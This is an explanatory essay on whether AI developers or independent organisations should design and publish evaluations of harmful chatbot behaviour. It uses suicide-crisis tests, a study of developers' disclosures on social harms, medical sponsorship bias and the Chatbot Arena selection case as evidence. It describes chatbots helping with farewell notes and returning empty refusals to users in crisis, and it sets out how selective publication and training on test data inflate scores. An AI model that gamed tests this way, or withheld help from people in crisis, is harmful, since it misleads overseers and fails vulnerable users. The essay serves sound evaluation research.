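# Who should design and publish evaluations of harmful AI behaviour: developers or independent organisations

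## What a harm evaluation is and who can control it

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of how it behaves. The companies that train and sell large chatbots, known as developers or labs, do much of this testing on their own products. They usually choose which harms to look for, write the tests, and decide how many of the results to publish. Researchers, legislators and the companies themselves disagree about how much of this work should go to organisations with no stake in the product.

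OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. To evaluate how a chatbot responds to people in a suicidal crisis, someone has to decide which replies are bad. Instructions for self-harm clearly are. It is harder to judge a reply that gives the number of a crisis line and then helps to polish a farewell letter, or one that gives the number and then becomes cold. Someone then has to build a test that catches the bad replies, and someone has to decide whether to publish how often the model failed.

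In October 2025 OpenAI made all of these decisions for its own model. More than 170 clinicians helped it write guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad replies. It then tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and reported that the new version behaved as desired 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

Ten months later Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco that studies AI behaviour, tested for the same harm from outside. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model variants from eight developers, and looked for 14 behaviours that it had defined with over 30 clinical experts. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but they still helped with creative writing when the details suggested that the story was about the user's own death. *An AI Chatbot Withdrew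 as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, from Sentio, an organisation that trains therapists, reports a different failure, in which the chatbot drew back as the user said more. Transluce also found newer models much more likely to direct people to human help, whereas research described in Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026) found that chatbots spot distress well but often fail to refer users to resources. The testers defined failure differently. They also used different models, dates and methods, so none of the results refutes another.

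### Social harm and catastrophic risk

Harm-related behaviour means anything a model says or does that can hurt its user, another person or a group. Social harm is harm to people or groups from the ordinary use of a system already in service, such as bad advice in a crisis, a wrong polling date, a hiring tool that marks down one group of applicants, or a leaked home address. Catastrophic risk concerns events such as an attack with a biological weapon. Social harms can be as grave as a suicide, but they mostly happen to one person at a time, through uses that the developer expects.

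Evaluations look for flaws in AI systems and can find them before anyone is hurt. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It distinguishes them from incidents, which are real events that have already led to harm, loss or a breach.

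Much of the published material on how outside testing is done concerns catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) as the subjects of its independent evaluations, but describes its outside mental health experts as advisory groups. There is a similar gap in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes. The guide leaves out "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and include most tests for social harm.

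### The parts of an evaluation suite

An evaluation suite measures one kind of behaviour and consists of test cases, a procedure for running them and a scoring method. *VERA-MH* (2026), a suite that tests chatbots' replies to people at risk of suicide, is a convenient example because its code is open.

A case is one situation that the tester puts to the model. In a validation study of VERA-MH, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the cases came from ten profiles of simulated users, each with one of four levels of suicide risk, who differed in how openly they talked about it. The result depends heavily on which cases the tester chooses. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to draw bad replies, and warned that its error rates therefore do not represent ordinary traffic. Testers may keep some cases secret, as a held-out set, because a model trained on the questions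 can score well on them without behaving well elsewhere.

The tester then runs the evaluation. The International Network calls a single attempt at a case a trial and the full set of operating procedures the protocol. The protocol covers which cases to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses. Small choices in the protocol matter. For example, the VERA-MH study capped each conversation at 20 turns or 4,000 words and always gave the chatbot the last turn, so that it could respond to a late disclosure. A tester must also choose whether to test the consumer app or the API, the interface through which software queries a model, often without the app's safeguards.

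The rubric is the written set of criteria for scoring an answer. VERA-MH's rubric has five: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it by asking, guides the person to human care, keeps the conversation supportive, and stays within the boundaries of what an AI should do. These criteria cover only safety, not whether the chatbot would help treat the person's condition.

A grader, human or machine, applies the rubric. Clinicians cannot read 50,000 conversations, so a language model usually does the grading and people check a sample of its work. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots in conversations with adolescents about mental health, chose its grader by comparing two models on 30 conversations that clinicians had already rated over two rounds of calibration. The clinicians still disagreed after both rounds, partly over how to weigh asking about risk unprompted against raising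 worries the teenager did not have. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. On the remaining quarter or so of replies, whoever writes the rubric is deciding a disputed clinical question as well as a technical one.

Finally, someone turns the grades into a score. OpenAI reported a single percentage for compliance with its own taxonomy, while Transluce reported a rate for each behaviour. Transluce found that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply, as when a model urges the user to seek support but still writes the farewell note. A single score can hide this, so separate rates have an advantage. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A test that only checked for a hotline number would have little construct validity as a measure of safety.

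### Who makes which decision

Control over an evaluation comes down to six decisions:

1. Which harm to test for.
2. What counts as failure.
3. How to run the test, including the model version and the cases.
4. How to read the result.
5. What to publish, whether in a system card (the document a developer issues with a model to describe its tests and risks), in a full release of transcripts, or nowhere.
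6. What to do about it: retrain the model, add a safeguard, delay a release, or leave things as they are.

Interpreting the result also leaves plenty of room for judgement. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) includes two different assessments of Transluce's report that both fit the data. An OpenAI representative said the report "shows encouraging progress", while Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said that models are not good at noticing distress behind a practical request and will still help with the task.

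Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely dictate the process because they hold the data and logs and control access to the models. They add that developers also control who tests and who pays. Control over these two choices lets developers influence all six decisions.

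A first-party evaluation is a developer's evaluation of its own model. A third-party evaluation comes from an organisation that neither built nor sells the model, even if the developer invited or paid it. Third-party evaluators differ widely in how much control they have over the evaluation.

| Arrangement | Who defines failure | Who runs the test | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests its own model | Developer | Developer | Developer |
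| Developer pays an outsider to test | Outsider or developer, depending on the contract | Outsider | Outsider, often subject to the developer's approval |
| Developer invites an outsider, who takes no payment | Usually the outsider | Outsider, with the access the developer grants | Outsider, often subject to the developer's approval |
| Outsider tests without an invitation | Outsider | Outsider, on the public product | Outsider |
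| Government institutes test | The institute, or the leader of a joint exercise | The same, sometimes with partners | The institutes, within any agreement with the developer |
| Outsider designs the test, developer runs it | Outsider | Developer | Developer, unless it has promised otherwise |

Payment and control of publication are separate matters. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. But OpenAI reviews and approves what assessors publish, for confidentiality and accuracy, and it describes no exception for those who decline payment. Apollo Research, an evaluator that works for developers, generally asks for a market rate and refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. This protects its conclusions from one kind of financial pressure, but its contract still determines what it can publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and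 OpenAI committed to "embedding" outside evaluators in their labs, with privileges close to those of employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses terms for such placements, warns that too much developer control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence.

An uninvited tester controls every decision about an evaluation except how the developer responds to the findings. The evaluation can be small. Researchers from RAND, Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital compiled 30 questions on suicide-related topics and compared the answers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with clinicians' judgement, as 404 Media reported. An outside group can also publish a blunt verdict. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls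 ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). However, uninvited testers see only what a customer sees, and they may face an account ban or a lawsuit. A safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from both, would remove those risks but would not give testers more access. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection at the time.

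Government institutes, seemingly the simplest case of outside control, divide the work unevenly among themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) traced the role of each of the ten member institutes in three joint tests, and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but no record shows it running a model, and the scoring followed a framework set elsewhere. Automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The records don't establish that the division of labour caused those errors, but the people best placed to notice them had the least say over the grading tools. In twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues also studied, control of the design alone never brought more than partial independence.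 That pattern may not hold generally, because the cases are few and the definition of independence already includes the ability to run tests.

When an outsider designs an evaluation suite and the developer runs it, the developer cannot loosen the definition of failure, but it can choose the model version, the settings and whether to disclose the score. Open suites such as VERA-MH make this arrangement possible, and Transluce plans to release its own tools. Ryan McBain, one of the researchers on the 30-question study, told 404 Media that developers could then point to transparent benchmarks that all users can review.

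Strictly defined, an independent evaluation is a third-party evaluation whose authors control its methods, conclusions and publication without pressure from the developer. Several entries in the table do not meet this definition.

### Who designs, and who publishes

The questions of who should design evaluations and who should publish them belong together, because a narrow design leaves little to publish, and even a good design is wasted if nobody is allowed to publish the results.

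One camp wants outsiders to lead on both. At a 2024 workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which organises outside testing, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results and makes them hard to compare. Brundage (2026) adds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) provides some evidence for the suspicion about motive, as it found developers' reporting weak where bad findings could hurt them. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect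 AI companies more than the public. That warning applies to independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria. Several US states have begun to legislate for them.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, puts the developer in charge and gives outsiders three functions. In confirmation, they check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, or tracing the reasoning from results to conclusions. In robustness work, they test the developer's safety claims with different methods or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. In supplementation, they provide expertise or additional staff for the developer's internal testing. These assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes, and the developer decides when to use them and how deep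 they go. The Forum argues that internal teams know their systems best, that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work, and that outside results are hard to compare without technical standards.

The Forum designed its scheme for severe risks such as help with weapons, so it needs adapting for social harms. In the crisis case, confirmation would mean rerunning OpenAI's 1,000 conversations under OpenAI's taxonomy. A rerun could reveal a wrong percentage, but if the taxonomy did not count a chatbot's withdrawal as a failure, the rerun would not count it either. A review of methods might identify that gap, but the developer would still decide whether to close it. Transluce's study is closer to robustness work, the only type of assessment in the scheme in which someone other than the developer defines failure. The clinicians who wrote model answers for OpenAI were doing supplementation.

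A third view is that developers and independent organisations should share the work. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, holds that self-assessment and independent evaluation are both important and do different jobs. Developers have ready access to the relevant material, and their internal methods were more mature at the time, but they may be more forgiving of themselves and often keep the results private. Two trade associations, one for software companies and one for insurers, told the agency that forced disclosure would make internal testing less thorough. That is a serious argument for leaving some internal work unpublished, and equally a reason to have a separate public test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, uses nine criteria to decide case by case whether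 governments, government contractors, grant-funded third parties or the companies themselves should develop an evaluation. It also acknowledges that developing a test and conducting one can be hard to separate.

Existing rules provide for assessment by the developer more often than by an independent third party. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either.

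## What developers test and publish about social harms, and why

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) contains the most complete count of what developers publish about social harms. A team led by Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh and Jenny Chim collected the documents that developers issued with 186 model releases, including system cards, technical reports, blog posts and press releases, along with 248 sources published after release. Outsiders wrote 211 of these later sources, developers wrote 17 about their own models, and in the other 20 a developer tested its own models alongside competitors' models. Collection ended in October 2025, so the newest models are missing.

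The researchers looked for seven subjects, which they call dimensions. Four concern the model's behaviour: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, and privacy. The other three concern what it takes to build and run the model: environmental impact, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. The study has no separate dimension for bad advice in a crisis or false voting information, because it deals with models before anyone builds them into a particular service.

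Sixteen volunteers scored the reports from 0 to 3 on each dimension. A report that had nothing on the subject, or only a generic reference, scored 0. A vague statement that the developer checks for bias scored 1, and a concrete result, such as a percentage on a named benchmark, scored 2 if the report left the method unclear. A report scored 3 if it explained the test well enough for a reader to understand the result and put it in context. The rules were looser for environmental and financial costs, where mentioning the type of chip could earn a 1 because a reader might be able to estimate these from it. Two volunteers independently scored the same item 390 times. They agreed exactly in 85% of cases and were within one point of each other in 96%.

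Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluations 2.64. The gap remained in a regression that controlled for the developer, its country and type of organisation, the year, and whether the model was open. In the six dimensions that outsiders had covered, the odds of a developer's report reaching a higher score were between about a ninth and a hundredth of the odds for an outside evaluation.

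| Dimension | Release reports with at least a vague mention | Outside results in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

The right-hand column adds up to far more than 248 because one outside source can supply results for many models. In the last row, only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned the labour behind data and moderation. No outside source covered it either, since an outsider can hardly learn what a company pays its labellers unless the company discloses it.

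Google's release reports averaged 1.30 across the seven dimensions, Meta's 1.18, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51. xAI's three releases scored zero on all seven. Much of Meta's average came from environmental reporting, where it scored 2.75 and Anthropic scored 0.

### The decline and the partial recovery

Release reports became less detailed over time. The average score for reporting on environmental costs was 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, 0.5 a year later and 0.27 in the second quarter of 2025. The score for bias fell later, from 1.0 in the third quarter of 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. Scores partly recovered in the following quarter, when the average across all seven dimensions rose from 0.28 to 0.66. The score for bias rose to 1.09 and the score for sensitive content rose from 0.55 to 1.36, but the score for environmental costs fell further, to 0.18.

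A single quarter's average is weak evidence of a trend. The last quarter contains only 11 releases, so one report that scored 3 instead of 0 would raise the average for that dimension by 0.27. The mix of developers also changes from quarter to quarter, so several releases from small firms can look like a general decline. Comparisons within one company avoid that problem, and they also show declines. Meta described its bias tests in detail when it released OPT, LLaMA 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely with its latest release in the dataset. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

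### How far the comparison holds

The scale measures how much detail a report gives, not the quality of the test, so a poor test described in full earns a 3 and a careful internal study that the developer sums up in one line earns a 1. The researchers acknowledge this and argue, correctly, that nobody can judge a test's quality without the details. But their scores still cannot show that outsiders test better than developers.

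Part of the gap also comes from how the researchers selected and scored the two groups of reports. They scored every release report on all seven dimensions and gave a zero for any that the report didn't address. They found outside work by searching for tests of each harm, so a university group that had studied only bias never received a zero for privacy. They kept only peer-reviewed papers from this search, and peer reviewers tend to demand the kind of detail needed to score a 3. They then added leaderboards and some papers that team members knew of.

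The study's tables allow a rough correction. The 186 release reports produced 1,302 scores, of which 873 were zeros, and the average was about 0.56. (The published figure of 0.77 is higher because it includes what developers reported after release.) Without the zeros, the release-time average rises to about 1.7. Developers who wrote anything about a subject at launch therefore scored about 0.9 points below the outside average, roughly half the published gap. The reports that developers issued after release average roughly 2, and they are a fairer match for outside papers because both were scored only on the subjects they covered.

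The study's firmest finding is that the launch documents contained nothing for two thirds of the combinations of model and subject. This matters because a school choosing a chatbot in launch week cannot use unpublished results. But the finding covers only what developers published, and they may well have run tests that they kept to themselves.

Outside evaluations also have large gaps. They concentrate on popular models, and most cover American and Chinese ones. The dataset has 134 outside results on sensitive content for Alibaba's models and 127 for Google's, but only one for the model from G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers also excluded reports from the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research and from the UK's AI Security Institute, because these deal with other risks, such as biosecurity. A developer with low scores may therefore have given outsiders considerable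 access to test for those other risks. Some members of the coalition behind the study had contributed to models or evaluations it covers. They disclosed this and scored that work by the same procedure as the rest.

### What the interviewees said

The researchers interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 to find out why reports look as they do. Five worked for companies, two for non-profit developers, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation. Seven were in the United States. The researchers found them through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations, and the interview guide called for showing the charts of the decline before asking for an explanation. The interviews therefore suggest possible reasons but are poor evidence of how common each one is.

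Some of the reasons were practical. An evaluator at a French company said that most of the seven dimensions lack meaningful tests and that new ones take a very long time to design. Someone at a non-profit said it did not have the research staff. Sensitive content gets the most attention partly because it is easier to define, at least once the tester has chosen a cultural setting.

Interviewees mentioned reputation more often. One academic explained that companies worry about toxic output because their risk management already covers it, whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to bad publicity. An interviewee who works on model design said the company played down bias "given the current political climate". Another, at a Canadian company, said the environment is a touchy subject and firms do not want to look bad on it, "so they just don't report anything". The model designer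 also said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

Developers have never reported much about privacy or moderation labour, plausibly because doing so is difficult. Difficulty cannot explain the decline in environmental reporting, because several developers published these figures in 2021 and 2022 and so evidently knew how. They may have become more concerned about their reputations or about commercial secrecy, since energy figures help rivals estimate how much computing power went into a model. Ten interviews are not enough to tell how much each mattered.

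### How true statements can add up to a misleading result

A developer with an interest in an evaluation's result can influence it without lying. It can choose which harms to test. For example, it might publish tests for hate speech, where its model does well, and run none on how the model responds to a user in a suicidal crisis. If it does test for self-harm, it has to define failure. Counting only replies that contain instructions may give a total near zero, while also counting help with a farewell letter will give a higher total from the same transcripts. The developer also chooses the test format, and single questions are easier to pass than long conversations in which the user reveals the danger gradually.

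The developer also chooses when to publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* reports that OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model, when a great many people were already using it. The developer can also publish nothing. None of these choices requires a false statement, and an honest employee could defend each one on its own.

Reiter (2025) suspects that something like this has happened with capability tests. OpenAI had modified a benchmark, and Reiter accepts that the changes were sensible and addressed real problems, but thinks OpenAI chose, from many possible fixes, the one that suited its own models best. Reiter also reports that another researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, ran a software-engineering benchmark on OpenAI's o1 model and got much lower scores than the company had published. The suspicion about the modified benchmark concerns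 motive, which outsiders can rarely prove when the choice itself is defensible.

Selective publication alone can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 10% of prompts of a certain kind, and its developer runs five reasonable tests of 200 prompts each. The results will vary by chance around the true rate, with a standard error (the typical size of that variation) of √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The lowest of five independent results is on average 1.16 standard errors below the true rate, which puts it at about 7.5% (10 − 1.16 × 2.1). A developer that publishes only that result will therefore understate the failure rate by about a quarter on average, even though everything in its report is accurate. With twenty tests, the lowest result averages about 6%.

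Bigger tests reduce this effect. With 20,000 prompts in each test, the lowest of the five failure rates would average about 9.75%. But bigger tests don't help if some are easier than others. If the true failure rates on the five tests were 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%, the developer could report a low rate without relying on chance by publishing only the first. Readers can allow for this selection only if they know how many tests the developer ran and the results of the others.

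### Evidence from medicine

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, so medical researchers have long experience with this problem. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. The literature search ran to 2015.

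Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors favoured a product, 63 or 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often. Yet they did about as well as the others on most checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. These standard checks did not detect whatever tilted the results. A company could, for instance, compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

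The review offers firm evidence that sponsors influence findings about whether products work, but much weaker evidence about side effects, the closest medical parallel to harmful AI behaviour. Only four papers compared how sponsored and other studies reported harms, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the difference could be in either direction.

Companies may also get favourable results innocently, by funding trials of drugs that are more likely to succeed. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this possibility by examining psychiatric trials in which different sponsors had compared the same drugs. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. The trials' observable features did not explain the difference, but publication bias, the tendency of unwelcome results to stay unpublished,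 played an important part. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers put a trial and its methods on record before they have the results, may overcome the bias.

Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, questions whether funding distorts results, arguing that nobody has identified a clear mechanism, that compelling evidence of a systematic error is lacking, and that industry influence should not count as a separate form of bias. Part of this disagreement is about terminology. If a company doesn't publish a trial with unfavourable results, we can call that publication bias without needing a second term, but the company still had a reason to withhold the trial. Oostrom's comparison of identical drugs is harder to explain away than the pooled averages.

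The size of the effect in medicine is weak evidence of its size in AI. But the opportunity for it is greater in AI, because a developer that evaluates its own model writes the test, runs it and decides whether to publish, and developers do not customarily register their plans beforehand.

### Evidence from an AI leaderboard

The best-documented case of selection in AI concerns general quality rather than harm. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where people type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

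*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena at the same time and could then choose which one to make public. It lists 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta tested its 27 just before launching Llama 4, and had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. The academic laboratories in the data had none. According to the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 versions then made one model public, which ranked second. The programmer Simon Willison also pointed out that the Llama 4 model that had done so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released.

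Choosing the highest score creates the same bias as choosing the lowest failure rate in the example of the five tests. Each version's measured score is its real quality plus some noise, so the best of several scores is too high on average. To see the effect in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the site without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

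The organisers disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. It also criticises a simulation in the original paper for using an arbitrary spread between versions. The original paper is inconsistent about that simulation. In one passage ten versions add about 100 points to the best score, and in another twenty versions add about 50. LMArena puts the real gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes come in. It adds that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed.

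Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The lead authors work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had put its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose. LMArena was defending its product. Its objections to the size of the effect are strong, and the figure of 100 points deserves little weight. But the overlapping intervals do not answer the main complaint. Two identical models would be expected to have overlapping intervals, and a company that picks the best of several scores is exploiting that noise. Giving all companies equal access does not remove the bias from the scores of those that use it.

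For harm evaluations, the most important part of LMArena's defence is that the error corrects itself, because people keep voting after a model's release. But a developer publishes the failure rate in a system card only once, so unless someone repeats the test, a lucky result stands for as long as people use the model.

The case also shows that having an outsider run the test can help very little. LMArena, a third party, designed the method, gathered the votes and calculated the scores, but companies could still choose which version the public saw. Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. But under the policy LMArena adopted in May 2025, it still sends an unreleased model's results privately to the developer. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score is labelled "provisional"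 until 2,000 new votes have come in.

A developer that knows a test can also train for it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard does not represent its own site because it is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model. This is a fair point about the leaderboard, but it is less reassuring about harm evaluations, many of which also use fixed questions and a language model as judge.

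### The case for the developers

Developers have legal and commercial reasons to be careful about what they publish. A failure rate in a system card can become evidence in a lawsuit that the company knew of a danger. Customers may also leave for a competitor that looks safer because it has published nothing. A journalist writing about chatbots and suicide, for example, can quote OpenAI's failure rates but will find no such figures in release reports like the three from xAI. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* recommends legal protection for developers that report in good faith, on the ground that fear of legal and reputational harm discourages disclosure.

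Developers also have information about their products that nobody else has. Only OpenAI could have estimated what share of its weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, because only OpenAI holds the conversations. Developers can fix the problems they find, so their tests have value even if no one outside the company reads the results. A private test halfway through training, when the model is still easy to change, may prevent more harm than a public one six months after release. One interviewee at a company said that evaluations let firms make an informed decision about how much risk to tolerate.

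Developers also publish some bad news. The clearest example is OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations, which gave failure rates for conversations about self-harm and suicide of 23% for the previous version of GPT-5 and 9% for the new one. These figures were bound to attract criticism, and no law obliged the company to publish them. The timing was favourable, however, because OpenAI could report the 23% together with the improvement. The company may have tested both versions together, so the timing doesn't show that it had been withholding the earlier figure. But we can infer little from this example about what OpenAI would publish if it had found a problem and no remedy.

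Google and Mistral are a second example, on environmental costs. Mistral's 11 releases in the dataset all scored zero on the subject, and Google's scores had fallen over time. Yet both companies later published environmental figures, for Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0, between about six months and a year and a half after releasing the models. The figures covered the environmental burden of the companies' own products, a subject on which one interviewee said companies prefer to say nothing. They came too late for anyone choosing a model at launch, but they confirm what the scores of about 2 for later reports suggest, that developers can report in detail when they decide to.

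In the dataset, such later reports account for about 31% of the results that developers published about their own models. To encourage more reporting, the French evaluator wanted a good common framework and automated tools, and other interviewees asked for standard templates, provided that these were practical. One person at a non-profit thought that better reporting would take legislation. A doctoral student in Britain who develops evaluations agreed that governments should work with technical experts, but preferred that the experts not necessarily come from the companies, for fear that the industry would write its own rules.

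## How to build an evaluation suite for one kind of harm

An organisation that wants to check a developer's account of a harm needs its own test, and independence does not make up for poor design. Building the test involves several stages, from defining the harm to calculating a margin of error. Independence improves the test itself at some of these stages, while at others it only gives readers more reason to trust the result.

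Replies to users at risk of suicide make a good example because several teams have described their suites in detail. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) was built at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages for its 718 conversations, and the team tested 25 models on them. *VERA-MH* uses a language model to play the user instead, and its published history shows what revision can change.

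### Defining the harm

A first definition of the harm might cover replies that encourage suicide or explain how to attempt it. Many existing tests also count a refusal as safe. For someone in crisis, though, a refusal is a failure, because clinicians want the chatbot to recognise the distress, help the person calm down and direct them to human help. When Rein and colleagues queried Claude Fable 5 through an API, up to 7.5% of attempts ended in an empty reply, and a test that counted refusals as safe would have recorded every one as a pass. The empty replies occurred in 34.2% of conversations with an increasingly agitated user, but in only 0.8% of those with a user planning suicide. The team could not tell whether Anthropic's filter or the service relaying the queries was responsible.

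Clinicians also know that people in crisis often turn down a referral, and that those with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to accept one. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit designed around this pattern, with 2,550 scripted conversations run on 17 chatbots in September 2026. In 99.7% of the conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help, so a test that stopped there would have found the chatbots almost identical. Once the user declined, the average number of refusals a chatbot persisted through before dropping the subject ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94, out of a possible 10, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

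Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. People who have been through a suicidal crisis can say when a repeated referral feels caring or dismissive, so there is good reason to consult them before settling the definition. The VERA-MH team invited comments for 60 days and heard from people with experience of suicidal thoughts as well as clinicians, researchers and AI developers.

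Independence improves the test most at this stage, because a developer has a reason to prefer a definition that its model already meets. But outsiders have interests too. VERA-MH comes from Spring Health, which sells mental health care, and its rubric marks chatbots down for failing to guide users to human care. That is sound clinical advice, but it also suits the company's business. In *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026), Spring Health urges employers and policymakers to require the standard when they adopt AI.

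### Turning the harm into visible failures

"Responds badly to a suicidal user" is too vague to score, so designers have to break it into behaviours a grader can see in a transcript. Rein and colleagues chose seven dimensions: recognising distress, compassion, de-escalation, practical resources, disclaimers (saying that the chatbot is not a clinician), avoiding moralising and avoiding harmful content. Each conversation has its own rubric of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria, and a clinician gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. The score is the combined weight of the criteria the reply meets, divided by the total weight. If a rubric had only two criteria, giving the number of a crisis line (weight 18) and acknowledging the user's pain (weight 12), a reply that did only the first would score 18 ÷ 30 = 60%.

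VERA-MH uses one rubric for every conversation. The grader works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, starting with those about the most serious failures. It stops scoring a dimension as soon as it finds a failure. From the result, a developer can see which behaviour lowered the model's rating, but not how many other failures the grader would have found further down the list.

Small ambiguities in the wording can cause a lot of disagreement between graders. The clinicians who checked DistressBench agreed on 89.5% of judgements about resources but only 75.1% of those about recognising distress. Rein and colleagues tested whether the distress was sometimes too subtle, or some criteria too vague about what the user had said, and found support for neither explanation. Their remaining explanation is that some clinicians wanted the reply to name the danger while others accepted a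 reply that only acted on it, and the instructions didn't specify which was right. The team could easily have missed the problem if several clinicians hadn't rated the same replies, because a language model will return a firm verdict even on an ambiguous criterion.

Using a model to draft the rubric saves time, but the drafting instructions can still affect the criteria after experts revise them. A Google model wrote the first drafts for DistressBench from clinicians' notes. The clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own, so the final text is largely theirs. But the drafting instructions listed all seven dimensions, so 669 of the 718 rubrics still contain a criterion about disclaimers, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one. The median model met only 8.3% of these criteria. Dropping them raised the models' scores by 0.2 to 3.9 percentage points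 and didn't change their ranking.

### Writing the cases

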